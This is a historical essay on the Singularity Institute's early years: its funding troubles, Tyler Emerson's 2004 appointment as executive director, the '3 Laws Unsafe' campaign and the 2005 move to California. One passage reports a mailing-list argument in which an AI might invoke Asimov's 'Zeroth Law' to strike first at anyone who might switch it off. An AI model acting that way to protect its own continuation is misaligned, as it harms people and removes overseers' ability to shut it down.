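# Tyler Emerson and the Singularity Institute's move to professional management, 2004

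## The institute without a manager, 2000 to early 2004

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small American nonprofit that set out in 2000 to build an artificial intelligence smarter than any human and benevolent towards all humans. It began in Atlanta, Georgia, around the work of one researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. It had no executive director to run its operations, fundraising and planning under the board until it appointed Tyler Emerson in March 2004. Most of the evidence for the years before then comes from mailing-list posts by the people involved.

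### Founders and aim

*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on the Timelines wiki that Issa Rice began, dates the incorporation to 27 July 2000 and names Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) as founders. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the institute's Wikipedia article, gives the date as 22 July and omits Sabine Atkins. The first version is safer because it relies on the institute's own "about" page. According to the Wikipedia text, Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, met through the Extropy chat list, where both had posted for several years. The list was popular with transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits.

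On its early tax returns the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". That purpose draws on three of the institute's own terms, the Singularity, seed AI and Friendly AI. Emerson (2004), in the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". Brain implants or genetic engineering might also produce such intelligence, but the institute expected AI to do so first. A seed AI is a program that starts out less intelligent than a human, redesigns itself to be a little smarter, and then uses the added intelligence for the next redesign. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals are benevolent and stay so as it grows more capable. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated Friendliness as a design problem, because he did not think a machine's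 psychology would resemble a human's unless somebody built it that way.

The founders meant the word "create" literally. In September 2000 Natasha Vita-More, a fellow transhumanist, asked on a mailing list whether the institute planned to study the coming Singularity or to exercise a belief system. "Neither," Yudkowsky answered. "We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, added that the futurist John Smart was already using his website to do "the other stuff", meaning spreading the idea, studying it and eventually holding conferences. Atkins signed as Director and Yudkowsky as Research Fellow. The institute therefore began as an engineering project and left publicity to others.

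The institute could not take tax-deductible gifts until spring 2001. On 8 April, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that it was now a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code and would accept donations by cheque or PayPal.

### The job Yudkowsky did not want

Yudkowsky had been thinking about how to staff such an institute for more than a year before it existed. In his first sketch, *NOW: What needs doing*, Yudkowsky (1999) called for a foundation with a few million dollars of seed money. It would hire him, and perhaps a few others, to finish an AI design, and a separate person to raise money, "someone to go around asking the major Silicon Tycoons for funding". That September, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, he asked how two older futurist nonprofits, the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, had found their first funders and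 their volunteers.

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published his full plan for the institute, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999). The institute would grow in stages as money arrived. A "skeleton" with a board and nonprofit status but no income would need $1,000 to $12,000 of legal work. Between $100,000 and $1 million would fund one or two software projects. Central offices, with a secretary and an accountant if needed, would come at a stage costing on the order of $10 million. His best guess for a proper start was $100,000, with access to $300,000 so that the work could continue for three years. He expected the money to come from private foundations and a few rich individuals, since even charities that courted small donors typically got 80% of their income from a few large ones.

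In the plan, Yudkowsky called the person who would run the institute the "founder". The founder would handle tax returns, call foundations, talk to donors, give press interviews, manage projects and write websites. Yudkowsky was unsure whether this person would chair the board, serve as executive director, or do both at first. "I am extremely reluctant to play the part of 'founder'," he wrote, because his own task was the AI and he lacked the personality for starting organisations. He asked anyone with the drive, charisma and planning talent to get in touch, and said he would consider imperfect candidates.

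Yudkowsky also required the candidate to be dedicated to the Singularity. He feared that a board of funders who had thought the idea "sounded cool" would lose their nerve, or start meddling with the design, when a working seed AI was ready to run. He wanted most of the board, and certainly its chair, to take the goal seriously. This condition must have made the search harder, because it excluded experienced charity administrators with no interest in superintelligence, which in 2000 must have been most of them.

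The institute had not found a manager when it incorporated, and six days later Yudkowsky was doing the paperwork he had hoped to hand to somebody else. Several people had advised the institute to avoid having employees if it could, so he planned to take his pay as a fellowship, at least until there was a coding project with several programmers. He asked a mailing list in *Research Fellowship rules?* (2000) whether a fellow had to file a withholding form, whether he should pay his taxes quarterly, and whether he could deduct health insurance.

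### Flare and the volunteers

In practice the institute was a website, some mailing lists and one paid researcher. The 2005 Wikipedia text describes it as existing mainly online, with donors who were mostly transhumanists and futurists. All three founders sat on the board. For anything beyond Yudkowsky's research and writing, including its first attempt at a team project, the institute needed people willing to work for little or no pay.

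The project was Flare, a programming language that the institute launched on 23 July 2001. Flare would store a program, its data and ideally its running state as XML, a text format in which a programmer can add new labelled elements to an existing item without breaking it. The designers called this property "annotative". It would suit a seed AI, because a program that is going to rewrite itself needs source code it can easily read and alter. Yudkowsky told KurzweilAI that existing tools for AI were inadequate and that Flare would "let the AI introspect and tinker with its own source code" (*XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched*, 2001).

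Dmitriy Myshkin, a programmer, became leader of the Flare Project on the board's recommendation. In his acceptance, *Fwd: flare announcement*, he looked forward to working with the open-source project's programmers and volunteers. The project's site listed a team of five, with Yudkowsky responsible for the specification and architecture. In its overview of the project, the Singularity Institute (2001) stated that Myshkin answered only to the board of directors, which was an unusually formal arrangement for a group this size. Yudkowsky had a seat on the board but could not give Myshkin orders as the resident researcher. The arrangement also left nobody on the staff to keep the project moving from week to week.

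The team had written no code when the overview went up, and hoped to write the first line in late August. According to the Wikipedia text, the institute "quietly shelved" Flare less than a year after the launch, having decided that inventing a language to solve AI reflected ignorance of the underlying theory. Timelines dates the official cancellation to 2003. Both accounts can be true if the work stopped in 2002 and the institute announced the cancellation later. The stated reason was intellectual, and there is no sign that better management would have saved the project. Without Flare, the institute depended more on theory, and Yudkowsky was the only person it paid to produce any. A draft of his next long paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, appeared in April 2002.

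Christian Rovner became volunteer coordinator on 6 September 2002, and a mailing list for volunteers followed on 7 October. Between those dates, Yudkowsky (2002) announced many new web pages in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, including an institute FAQ, twelve short introductory articles and an essay on why small donations matter. The Wikipedia text calls Rovner's position full-time, but it also calls Emerson, who arrived in 2004, the institute's second full-time employee, so Rovner was probably unpaid. By May 2004 the volunteers were meeting in an online chat room every Sunday evening to plan their work, and Emerson singled out Rovner for making progress in each of the previous eight weeks.

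Volunteers could write web pages and speak at events, but the institute still needed money to pay its researcher. One volunteer, Michael Anissimov, gave a talk at the TransVision conference at Yale in 2003.

### November 2002

Five weeks after the new website went up, Brian Atkins told supporters that he and Sabine Atkins could no longer support the institute "materially" because of a long series of personal financial problems. They would stay on the board, and he stressed that their opinion of the work had not changed. The institute's main fund, which held other people's donations, was unaffected. The couple had been paying for Yudkowsky's Research Fellowship, the institute's only paid research position.

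Yudkowsky (2002) set out the figures the same day, 7 November, in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*. The fellowship had paid $24,000 a year, and the Atkinses had also let him live rent-free on property they owned. He thought he would need about $32,000 to replace both, which values the housing at about $8,000. He could survive on $24,000 but would probably have to give up conferences. An earlier major donor had stepped in with enough money to last from November through the end of February 2003. After that he would live on savings, and when those ran low he would look for a job that left him some mental energy for AI. He called that outcome a failure because he did not believe anyone could do the work part-time.

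The institute did not pay Yudkowsky from its main fund because he was a director as well as the fellow, so he helped to govern the body that would be paying him. To keep this conflict of interest away from the general account, the institute used a donation for the fellowship only if the donor had specifically released it for that purpose. The institute had imposed this rule on itself, and Yudkowsky pointed out that the law did not require it. The rule was a sensible safeguard for a board this small, but it meant that the institute could have money in the bank while its one researcher went without pay. All of Yudkowsky's income now depended on donors earmarking money for the fellowship, and he had to persuade them himself.

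He did not expect much from large foundations because he thought their mandates were too narrow, their funding cycles too slow, and their committees too afraid of looking foolish. He thought small foundations whose founders could decide quickly were more likely to give, and individuals the most likely. He asked readers for leads and told them not to suggest Bill Gates.

The replies show what the institute lacked. In *Re: Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, the programmer Hal Finney (2002) advised him to list what he had accomplished in the past year or two, compare it with his earlier goals, and write down new goals for the next 12 to 24 months, since any funder would want to see them. Finney also urged him to get a degree for credibility, as the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had done. Grigg (2002), in *RE: The nature of academia*, quoted another correspondent who thought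 that detailed, referenced writing in the style of a grant proposal would bring in more money, along with demonstrations of interim milestones.

In *The nature of academia*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued at length against Finney's suggestion of getting a degree. He said that Drexler had played by the rules, yet the people who mocked nanotechnology had kept mocking it. A doctorate would take four to eight years, and the institute could recruit someone who already had one if it ever needed to. This position is defensible, but he did not address Finney's other suggestion, the list of results and goals. That advice was easier to follow and probably more useful, and it described work that executive directors routinely do.

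The Wikipedia text omits the episode and describes 2002 as the institute's best year yet, with funding doubling every year since the start. Total receipts may well have risen, but a charity that loses the couple who pay its only researcher is in trouble whatever its annual total. Yudkowsky had warned of this in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he wrote that a "shoestring operation" relies on extraordinary effort for everyday business and has no slack when something unexpected goes wrong.

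### The call for an executive director

On 30 April 2003, two months after the stopgap money was due to run out, Yudkowsky posted "Singularity Institute - update" to SL4, the mailing list he had started in 2000 for discussing superintelligence and related subjects. According to Timelines' summary of the post, he said the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on the theory and practice of rationality, but he had no comparable plan for finding a director.

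The institute could not start building a seed AI without programmers, and it could not pay programmers when it had struggled to find $24,000 for one fellow. Raising that kind of money meant months of letters, calls and proposals. In 2000 Yudkowsky had guessed that grant proposals alone might be "a full-time job for someone", and working on them took time from the research that donors were paying for. Under the fellowship rule he was also soliciting gifts for his own salary, a request that a colleague could have made more easily and that donors would have trusted more from someone else. In the spring of 2004 the institute was still trying to raise him a subsistence salary through a challenge grant.

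He had also made clear before the institute existed that he did not want to be its administrator and did not think he would be good at it. Ten months after the SL4 post, the institute appointed someone who wanted the job.

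## Emerson's appointment and the new division of work, spring 2004

By March 2004 Tyler Emerson was executive director of the Singularity Institute. By 2003 he had been vice president of the Institute for Accelerating Change, an educational nonprofit in Los Angeles whose president was John Smart. It held a conference at Stanford University that September on the accelerating pace of technology. In 2000, Brian Atkins had been content to leave this kind of work to Smart.

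### From conference promoter to executive director

In *The World's First Singularity Conference*, posted to SL4 eight days before the event opened, Emerson (2003) offered readers $50 off the regular price of $395. The 24 speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Eric Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, along with well-connected Silicon Valley figures such as the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson and the publisher Tim O'Reilly. Emerson's title presented the event to SL4 as a Singularity conference, but its real name was the Accelerating Change Conference. The press release he pasted below his offer emphasized Moore's Law and the future of business, and used the word "singularity" only once, in a paragraph about Goertzel's talk.

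In the release, Emerson promoted the conference dinner, where each table of eight would discuss one question and a volunteer would report the answers to the room. He thought every event should have such a dinner because it improved networking. According to the Wikipedia text copied in *Yudkowsky*, Emerson and Smart organised the conference together. Emerson's title makes that plausible, but it is unclear how much of the organising he did.

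Little else is on record about his career before 2004. *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, publicity for a later event, calls him a "long-term philanthropy executive", which probably means that he was interested in long-term causes, not that he had spent decades in charity work. He met Yudkowsky's condition, set in 2000, that whoever ran the institute should care about the Singularity. He was already posting to SL4 and had helped run an event that brought together many of the people the institute wanted to reach.

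Accounts of his appointment differ by a week. Emerson (2004), in the first issue of the institute's bulletin, dated 18 May, wrote that the institute had announced him on 4 March. Wikipedia gives 11 March as the date the institute hired him. Timelines gives the range 4–11 March, citing the bulletin and the institute's news page. Since the bulletin has only the earlier date, the later one probably comes from the news page. Perhaps the institute told its supporters on the 4th, and he started work or the website was updated on the 11th. For the announcement itself, 4 March is safer because Emerson recorded it within three months. Timelines cites no post from that day, although for the next appointment, in April, it cites the SL4 message in which Emerson announced it. The bulletin is therefore the closest thing to an original announcement.

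If Rovner was an unpaid volunteer, the Wikipedia text presumably counts Yudkowsky as the first full-time employee. Yudkowsky may not strictly have been an employee, however, because a fellowship was meant to spare the institute from having employees. If that arrangement still held, Emerson may have been the first employee in the legal sense. The bulletin doesn't give Emerson's pay.

### Who did what

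Emerson wrote that he would be "responsible for guiding the Institute". He listed his focus as nonprofit management, marketing, relationship fundraising (maintaining long-term ties with individual donors), leadership and planning. His stated aim was a larger and more cohesive community with the resources to develop Friendly AI.

Emerson's job was close to that of the "founder" Yudkowsky had tried to find in 2000. Yudkowsky had pictured somebody calling foundations and a few rich individuals, whereas Emerson meant to build a base of supporters first. That was a reasonable place to start for an institute that had lost its main patrons in 2002 and had little to show a foundation.

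The bulletin is the best sample of his early work. He planned to send it every two months and filled the first issue with 16 items, including appeals for money and help, staff news, and a list of new or revised web pages. The donations page now offered monthly and yearly giving. Other pages invited feedback and helped visitors tell friends about the institute. Emerson described giving to the institute as "rational philanthropy", arguing that greater intelligence would make every other humanitarian problem, including Alzheimer's disease and AIDS, easier to solve. By December the institute was issuing a quarterly newsletter under another name, the *Singularity Update*, so the original schedule seems not to have lasted the year.

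Emerson also printed an endorsement from Anders Sandberg, science director of the think tank Eudoxa. Sandberg described the institute's research as a bold attempt on a problem about the limits of human and artificial intelligence, which the mathematician Stephen Smale had set for the next century. Getting statements from people with some standing was a much easier way to gain a little credibility than the degree Yudkowsky had refused to take.

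Yudkowsky remained Research Fellow, responsible for the theory of Friendly AI. That May he wrote *Collective Volition*, which proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and take its goals from that. He also answered a related question in the bulletin, from a reader who had asked whether figures such as Gandhi represented the "heart" of humanity for his purposes. Yudkowsky replied that the important point was that ordinary people could recognise Gandhi as better than themselves, whether or not he was as good as his reputation. This meant that they shared his moral frame of reference and could improve within it. Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI could improve in the same way, up to the best human level or past it.

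Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, became advocacy director on 7 April. Emerson called him one of the more prominent voices in the Singularity community. His job was to represent the institute at conferences, approach potentially sympathetic communities and individuals, and write for a wider audience. He took on some of the publicity work that might otherwise have fallen to Yudkowsky.

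According to the Wikipedia text, Anissimov's role was part-time and formal, and the institute hired him full-time only in August 2005. Emerson listed him with the staff in the bulletin but also thanked him as one of nine volunteers, so he may well have been unpaid at first. The institute could give him a title without paying him, and a title helped someone who was going to speak for it in public.

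The volunteers did much of the remaining work. Emerson had added browser access to their Sunday meetings for people without chat software. He was looking for designers, writers and promoters for a summer website, "3 Laws Unsafe", and had few places to find them besides the volunteers. The staff may also have been scattered, since Emerson's contact number in the bulletin had a south-western Missouri area code and the institute's number was in Atlanta.

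It is much less clear who could overrule whom. The institute had explicitly described Myshkin's standing as leader of Flare, but Emerson did not describe his own. He wrote that "the Singularity Institute" had announced him, without saying who had chosen him or whom he reported to. He did not list the board's members in the bulletin either, but he directed readers to a revised "About us" page that covered the board and staff.

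An executive director normally works under the board. Yudkowsky and both Atkinses were on the board in late 2002, and Timelines records no departure before Emerson's arrival. If the board was unchanged, Emerson answered to a small group that included Yudkowsky, whose salary he was trying to raise. He would then probably have run operations and fundraising, but could hardly have directed Yudkowsky's research as a manager directs staff. It is unclear from the bulletin whether Emerson could set Yudkowsky a deadline, or whether either of them could hire a programmer without the board.

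### Donors in March and April

Emerson published the names of donors from his first two months and the amounts they gave, leaving out the name of one who wished to remain anonymous. The total below assumes that everyone with a monthly pledge paid it twice.

| Kind of gift | Donors | Amounts | March and April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Edwin Evans, Mikko Rauhala | $7,000 and $1,200 | $8,200 |
| One-time | Michael Wilson, one anonymous | $200 each | $400 |
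| Monthly | Jason Joachim, David Hansen, three others | $150, $100 and three of $10 | $560 |
| Total | Nine donors | | $9,160 |

Evans gave about three-quarters of the money. He and Rauhala together gave 90%, more than the 80% that Yudkowsky had described in *The Plan to Singularity* as the typical share from the largest donors. Without Evans, the institute would have received $2,160 in two months, barely more than one month of the old $24,000 fellowship, and it now had two full-time people.

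The pledges were the only income Emerson could plan around, and they came to $280 a month, or $3,360 a year, about a seventh of the fellowship. More than half of that came from Joachim, who had also pledged $2,000 towards the challenge grant for Yudkowsky's salary. The other four pledges came to only $130 a month. Emerson asked everyone who supported the institute in principle to become a regular donor, even at $10.

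The gifts are weak evidence of how well Emerson was doing. The list does not date them, so Evans may have given his $7,000 before Emerson started, or may have decided to give it without his prompting. Emerson also did not show which gifts, if any, the donors had released for the fellowship, and the institute's rule required their release before the money could go to Yudkowsky. The separate appeal for Yudkowsky's salary suggests that ordinary donations did not cover it.

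Two months is also a short sample, but the institute's receipts for the whole year were still modest. *SIAI—An Examination* (Reinhart, 2011) lists its 2004 tax return as a Form 990-EZ, a short form that a charity could then use only if its gross receipts for the year were under $100,000.

Evans at least illustrates why a small charity would pursue relationship fundraising. In December 2010, after Emerson had left, Evans and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, offered to match donations to the institute up to $125,000.

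### A team for a project that could not begin

The centrepiece of the institute's work, according to the bulletin, was an "upcoming software development project" to build a Friendly seed AI. The design was reportedly nearly finished, and was a much more comprehensive version of the one in Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. The theory of Friendliness was further behind, and the institute would not start the project without it. Its policy was not to begin any project that carried a major risk to humanity's survival until it had proof that the net result would be good for everyone.

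In the meantime the institute wanted to assemble the team, and Emerson called the search for developers a top priority. He asked for people with expertise in software engineering and cognitive science who were also committed to the Singularity. Two members were already confirmed, one of them Yudkowsky. The other was probably Michael Wilson, a British software engineer whom the institute named an associate researcher on 1 June. One of the $200 donors has the same name. Volunteers who were good enough might be able to start at once, part-time or full-time.

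Recruiting before the theory was ready made some sense. Yudkowsky wanted exceptional people, who would take a long time to find and could help with the theory while they waited. But the institute was asking them to join a project with no start date and no visible money for salaries.

The condition for starting the AI project was also less definite than it looked. In the item on the project, the institute required proof of a good outcome for all of humanity, a standard that nobody knew how to meet. In the appeal for Yudkowsky's salary, a few paragraphs earlier, the theory had only to be "sufficiently complete" for the project to begin responsibly. Emerson did not say who would judge when it was complete enough. The person best able to judge was Yudkowsky, who was writing the theory. This made the project awkward to sell to funders, who would want goals with dates, as Hal Finney had warned.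 Emerson could offer them only "strong progress", with no date attached.

The same bulletin carried an extract from the institute's FAQ that had a different emphasis. The institute wrote that it worked on AI rather than, for example, connecting brains to computers because AI was easier for a small organisation to start on and would probably arrive first. It concluded that "to accelerate the singularity, one should accelerate the development of Artificial Intelligence", and that to protect the Singularity one should make sure the AI was Friendly.

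The FAQ and the policy are technically compatible. An institute could hurry to finish a safe AI before anyone careless finished theirs, and still refuse to switch on an unsafe one. The FAQ is harder to defend as advice to the rest of the world, because faster progress in AI generally would leave less time to finish the theory the institute was waiting for.

The extract may have been old. Yudkowsky had first put the FAQ online in October 2002, and Emerson had more urgent pages to revise in his first ten weeks. The site still had outdated text two years later. In the comments on Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a reader named Kip quoted another page that gave the institute's purpose as accelerating the Singularity, and asked why people who feared a disaster would want that. Emerson answered that the institute meant to find out whether Friendly AI was viable and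 to build it only if the research supported doing so. He conceded that the quoted text had given a wrong impression and that some of the site was four or five years out of date.

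## The first year's campaign, fundraising and advisers, 2004

Emerson's most visible project in 2004 was "3 Laws Unsafe", a website he was recruiting volunteers for in May. The film *I, Robot*, which 20th Century Fox was to release on 16 July, took its title from Isaac Asimov's collection of stories about robots that obey Three Laws. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. The institute wanted to persuade people who knew the Laws from fiction that the Laws were the wrong way to build a moral AI.

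### "3 Laws Unsafe"

Michael Anissimov's website, AcceleratingFuture, already had a short entry making the case against Asimov's Laws, titled *Asimov Laws* (2004). The writer, presumably Anissimov, called the Laws far too simple and too open to interpretation for serious engineering. A word such as "harm" seems basic to people because they understand it without effort, but a programmer would have to reproduce all the complexity behind it. The writer also objected to restraining an AI by rules, arguing that the Laws assume that making an AI friendly is like coercing a human into being friendly, and that a machine could never be a moral agent, let alone a kinder one than a human.

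The argument about words was more persuasive in 2004, when programmers had no good way to give a machine the ordinary meaning of "harm". The objection to coercion held only if someone could build a mind with good goals from the start, and the institute had not finished the theory for that.

Asimov's own stories are often about the Laws going wrong. Emerson acknowledged this in the bulletin and presented the campaign as a continuation of Asimov's work. The film gave the institute a chance to make a familiar argument to a much larger audience.

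The institute had made the plan public by 10 May, eight days before the bulletin. Its web page *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004) invited readers to join the mailing list where volunteers would plan the campaign, and to ask for the address of an internal wiki. The volunteers had about nine weeks to prepare. In the bulletin, Emerson added that the campaign's site should be a blog and rank high in searches for phrases related to the film. People looking up the film would then come across the institute.

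The plan set off an argument on extropy-chat, a transhumanist mailing list. Mike Lorrey suggested several ways the Laws might fail. Programming languages change the definitions of their commands over time, he said, and very few people can read machine code well enough to check that a compiler has translated a rule faithfully. An AI might also decide it had become a god, in which case laws for robots would no longer apply to it.

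Adrian Tymes (2004), in *"3 Laws Unsafe" by the Singularity Institute*, answered these points one by one. He wrote that core commands such as "and" do not change, and that programmers had examined the common compilers so thoroughly that hidden tampering was very unlikely. To stop an AI from redefining itself, he would have each law refer to "this unit" instead of "a robot". But he thought Lorrey was right overall, and added the example of the "Zeroth Law" from Asimov's later stories, which puts humanity as a whole above any individual. An AI that thought its own survival vital to humanity could use that law to justify striking first at anyone who might switch it off.

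Lorrey and Tymes disagreed about which weaknesses were real, but neither defended the Laws. They hardly needed the campaign, which was meant for people who had never thought about the problem.

According to the 2005 Wikipedia text copied in *Yudkowsky*, the site opened on 14 July, two days before the film. The press release, *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson 2004), followed a day later. In it, Emerson promised articles by several authors, a weekly poll, a blog about the film and the Laws, a reading list and a free newsletter. Anissimov admitted in the release that AI had "a dubious history of false starts", but he expected faster computers and better brain science to produce it eventually. Emerson called the constraints in the film "extremely dangerous" and contrasted them with the institute's own "detailed approach". The contrast flattered the institute,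 because its theory of Friendliness was still unfinished and a reader who gave up on the Laws had no complete alternative to adopt.

On the day the film opened, the popular technology and culture blog Boing Boing ran three sentences under the words "Tyler Emerson says". Most of the wording came from the press release. Slashdot, a technology news site that relied on stories from its readers, published nearly the same text from a user called tyleremerson. Its editors put the text above a film review by another reader, Rob Carr. The combined story, *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*, drew 639 comments, but many of the commenters probably came to discuss the film. On Physics Forums, a user named Ontoplankton recommended "several articles" on the new site, so at least some of the promised material was ready in time.

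The Wikipedia text calls the site a success because people discussed it widely and Slashdot linked to it. This is evidence of attention on one weekend, but it is unclear how many people visited or whether any became donors, volunteers or programmers. But Emerson had put the institute's name and argument on two widely read sites on the film's opening day, at what must have been little cost. Of the year's results, this one most clearly came from the new management. The volunteers presumably did much of the building, but Emerson planned the campaign within ten weeks of his appointment and supplied the text that both sites used.

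### A salary for Yudkowsky

In May, Emerson described a challenge grant that was meant to pay the institute's researcher. He would first find major donors willing to pledge a total of $10,000. The institute would then open a 90-day appeal in which those donors matched every gift, so that $10,000 from other supporters would become $20,000. Jason Joachim had pledged $2,000, which left $8,000 to find before the appeal could begin. Even a fully successful appeal would raise less than the $24,000 a year that the fellowship had paid before 2003.

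Donors would know that all the money from the appeal was for Yudkowsky's salary, so the scheme fitted the institute's rule on earmarked gifts. The rule was apparently still in force. Brandon Reinhart, who went through the institute's tax returns for *SIAI—An Examination*, found notes in them that no public funds had gone into Yudkowsky's research grants, since he was also an officer. Yudkowsky had asked for his own salary in 2002, and the appeal spared him from doing so again.

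Emerson evidently found his major donors. According to *Yudkowsky*, the appeal ran from July to October and raised $35,000 in three months. The dates fit the 90-day plan, but the total is $15,000 more than the plan allowed for. Perhaps more donors offered matching money over the summer and the institute raised the limit, or supporters kept giving after the matching money ran out. It is also unclear whether the $35,000 includes the matching gifts. If it does, and the major donors matched every dollar, they gave $17,500 and other supporters gave the same amount.

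The $35,000 figure is plausible, but it rests on a Wikipedia article that anyone could edit. The 2005 text gives no source for it, and Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011) repeats it without a citation. Timelines takes several of its 2004 entries from the institute's news page but does not list the appeal.

The institute's tax return for 2004 neither confirms nor rules out the $35,000 figure. Reinhart reports a year-end balance of $32,445.76 but thinks the correct sum was $32,450.41, because someone had added a line wrongly. He gives the error as $4.86, although his two figures differ by $4.65. The 2005 return starts from the corrected balance. A year-end balance also includes other gifts and money left over from earlier years, less everything the institute spent, so the $32,450 doesn't show how much of the $35,000 remained.

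Total receipts for the year were probably between $44,000 and $100,000. The upper limit comes from the short tax form that the institute used. The lower limit adds the $35,000 to the roughly $9,160 that donors gave in March and April, and depends on the accuracy of the Wikipedia figure. Reinhart found a surplus in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008, so the institute must have spent less than it received in 2004. Because it had also run surpluses before Emerson arrived, the 2004 surplus is weak evidence of his effect. Reinhart dates the marked rise in donations to 2006.

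The balance was also small for an organisation with two full-time people. It would have covered Yudkowsky's needs for one more year, by his own 2002 estimate, and left almost nothing for Emerson or a programmer.

If the appeal did raise $35,000, it brought in enough in three months to fund the old fellowship for almost a year and a half. Emerson plausibly deserves much of the credit, since he had set it up and was seeking the major donors. But he depended on a few committed people who already knew the institute, such as Joachim. These relationships could become very valuable. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Edwin Evans, who had given $7,000 that spring, among the contributors who have each given at least $500,000, though Emerson's successors also helped secure that support.

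### Advisers, Toronto and Canada

According to *Yudkowsky*, on 14 October the institute announced an advisory board made up of Nick Bostrom, by then a philosopher at Oxford, and Christine Peterson, vice president of policy at the Foresight Nanotech Institute (formerly the Foresight Institute). Ray Kurzweil joined later that year, as did Aubrey de Grey, an ageing researcher who had co-founded a prize for extending the lives of mice.

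Advisory board members lend a charity their names and perhaps some advice, but they have no vote on what it does. Emerson had already sought this kind of credibility in May, through Anders Sandberg's endorsement.

Bostrom and Kurzweil had already spoken at the 2003 conference that Emerson helped to organise, but Yudkowsky had been making contacts for longer. In May 2001 Kurzweil's website published *What is Friendly AI?*, a short paper from the institute, and in 2003 Yudkowsky gave a talk at a Foresight gathering. It seems likely that Yudkowsky's work had interested these people and that Emerson gave them something formal to join. According to Wikipedia, by 2011 Kurzweil was one of the institute's directors, and Bostrom, Peterson and de Grey were still advisers, alongside the investor Peter Thiel.

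In August the institute had been a sponsor of TransVision 2004, the annual conference of the World Transhumanist Association, at the University of Toronto. The list of speakers that Emerson printed in May included Bostrom, who chaired the association, and de Grey. Emerson told supporters that members of the institute would attend or give presentations, but did not say how much the sponsorship cost. Tickets were $100 to $150. The audience was friendly and already familiar to the institute from Anissimov's talk the year before. The sponsorship probably helped the institute more with existing sympathisers than with the public it was trying to reach through "3 Laws Unsafe".

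Michael Roy Ames, one of the nine volunteers Emerson had thanked in the bulletin, formed a Canadian branch in 2004 so that donors there could get tax relief. Emerson may have encouraged the project, but Ames deserves the credit for it. The July press release mentioned the branch, so it existed in some form before the Toronto conference. By November 2005 the Canada Revenue Agency had recognised it as a charity.

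The quarterly newsletter that began in December, the *Singularity Update*, is easier to link to the executive director, who had started the bulletin in May. Each issue was to report on the institute's previous three months, which gave donors a regular account of results, much as Hal Finney had advised in 2002.

### Research alongside

Emerson had much less to do with the year's research. In June the institute appointed Michael Wilson as its second official researcher. At about the same time it published *Becoming a Seed AI Programmer*, a kind of job description for people who wanted to join the development team. Reinhart names only Yudkowsky as a recipient of the research grants in the 2004 accounts, so Wilson was probably unpaid.

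Yudkowsky wrote *Collective Volition* in about May, but the institute did not announce it on its website until 16 August, according to Timelines. He had joked in it that it should not become "dreadfully obsolete" until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. "3 Laws Unsafe" launched and the challenge grant began during the delay, and the small staff may have been too busy to announce the paper sooner.

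Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the paper improved on the institute's earlier guidelines, which had relied on words like "good" without defining them. But in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he doubted that the wishes an AI predicted for all of humanity would converge on a single answer. If they did not, Yudkowsky's system would not create superintelligent minds, but another group could still create them by a different method.

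Hibbard also accused Yudkowsky of inconsistency. Yudkowsky had dismissed proposals to base an AI's values on human happiness, including Hibbard's own, because such an AI might fill the universe with smiley faces. Yet he assumed that his own system would recognise human screams. This objection is weaker, because an AI could tell a smiley face from a happy person and still make smiley faces if its goal had been badly specified.

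Hibbard's criticism of the institute's strategy was harder to answer. He read the paper as advice to ignore the politics of AI, and he inferred that people were supposed to give the institute their money and time so that it could build AI first. He found it hard to imagine the institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. The institute had about $32,450 in the bank at the end of 2004, so it could not show that he was wrong.

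## California, Thiel and the Singularity Summit, 2005 to 2009

In early 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area. Timelines dates the move to 2 February, citing the institute's news page. LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area*, a wiki article on the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, quotes the notice from that page. The institute wrote that Emerson and Anissimov were living in the Bay Area, "along with SIAI Research Fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky (since February)". It expected to "stay in better contact with donors" and to find more team members and collaborators.

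The words "since February" seem to refer only to Yudkowsky, so the other two may have arrived at a different time. The institute had little to move besides its people. Emerson had used a Missouri phone number in May 2004, and the three may never have lived near one another before.

The stated reason fits Emerson's interest in relationship fundraising, which is easier to do in person. Yudkowsky had also hoped since 1999 that someone would ask wealthy people in Silicon Valley for funding. The move was still bold for a charity that had ended 2004 with about $32,450, since the Bay Area was expensive to live in.

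### The supposed change of purpose

Yudkowsky began to worry that AI might be dangerous before the institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005. Timelines places his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality somewhere between 2000 and 2003. By May 2004, when Emerson sent out his first bulletin, the institute already had a policy against starting any project that might threaten humanity's survival without proof of a good outcome. A common account nevertheless attaches more importance to the move. It says that the founders set out in 2000 to speed up AI, that Yudkowsky later began to worry about the danger, and that the institute turned to managing it when it reached Silicon Valley.

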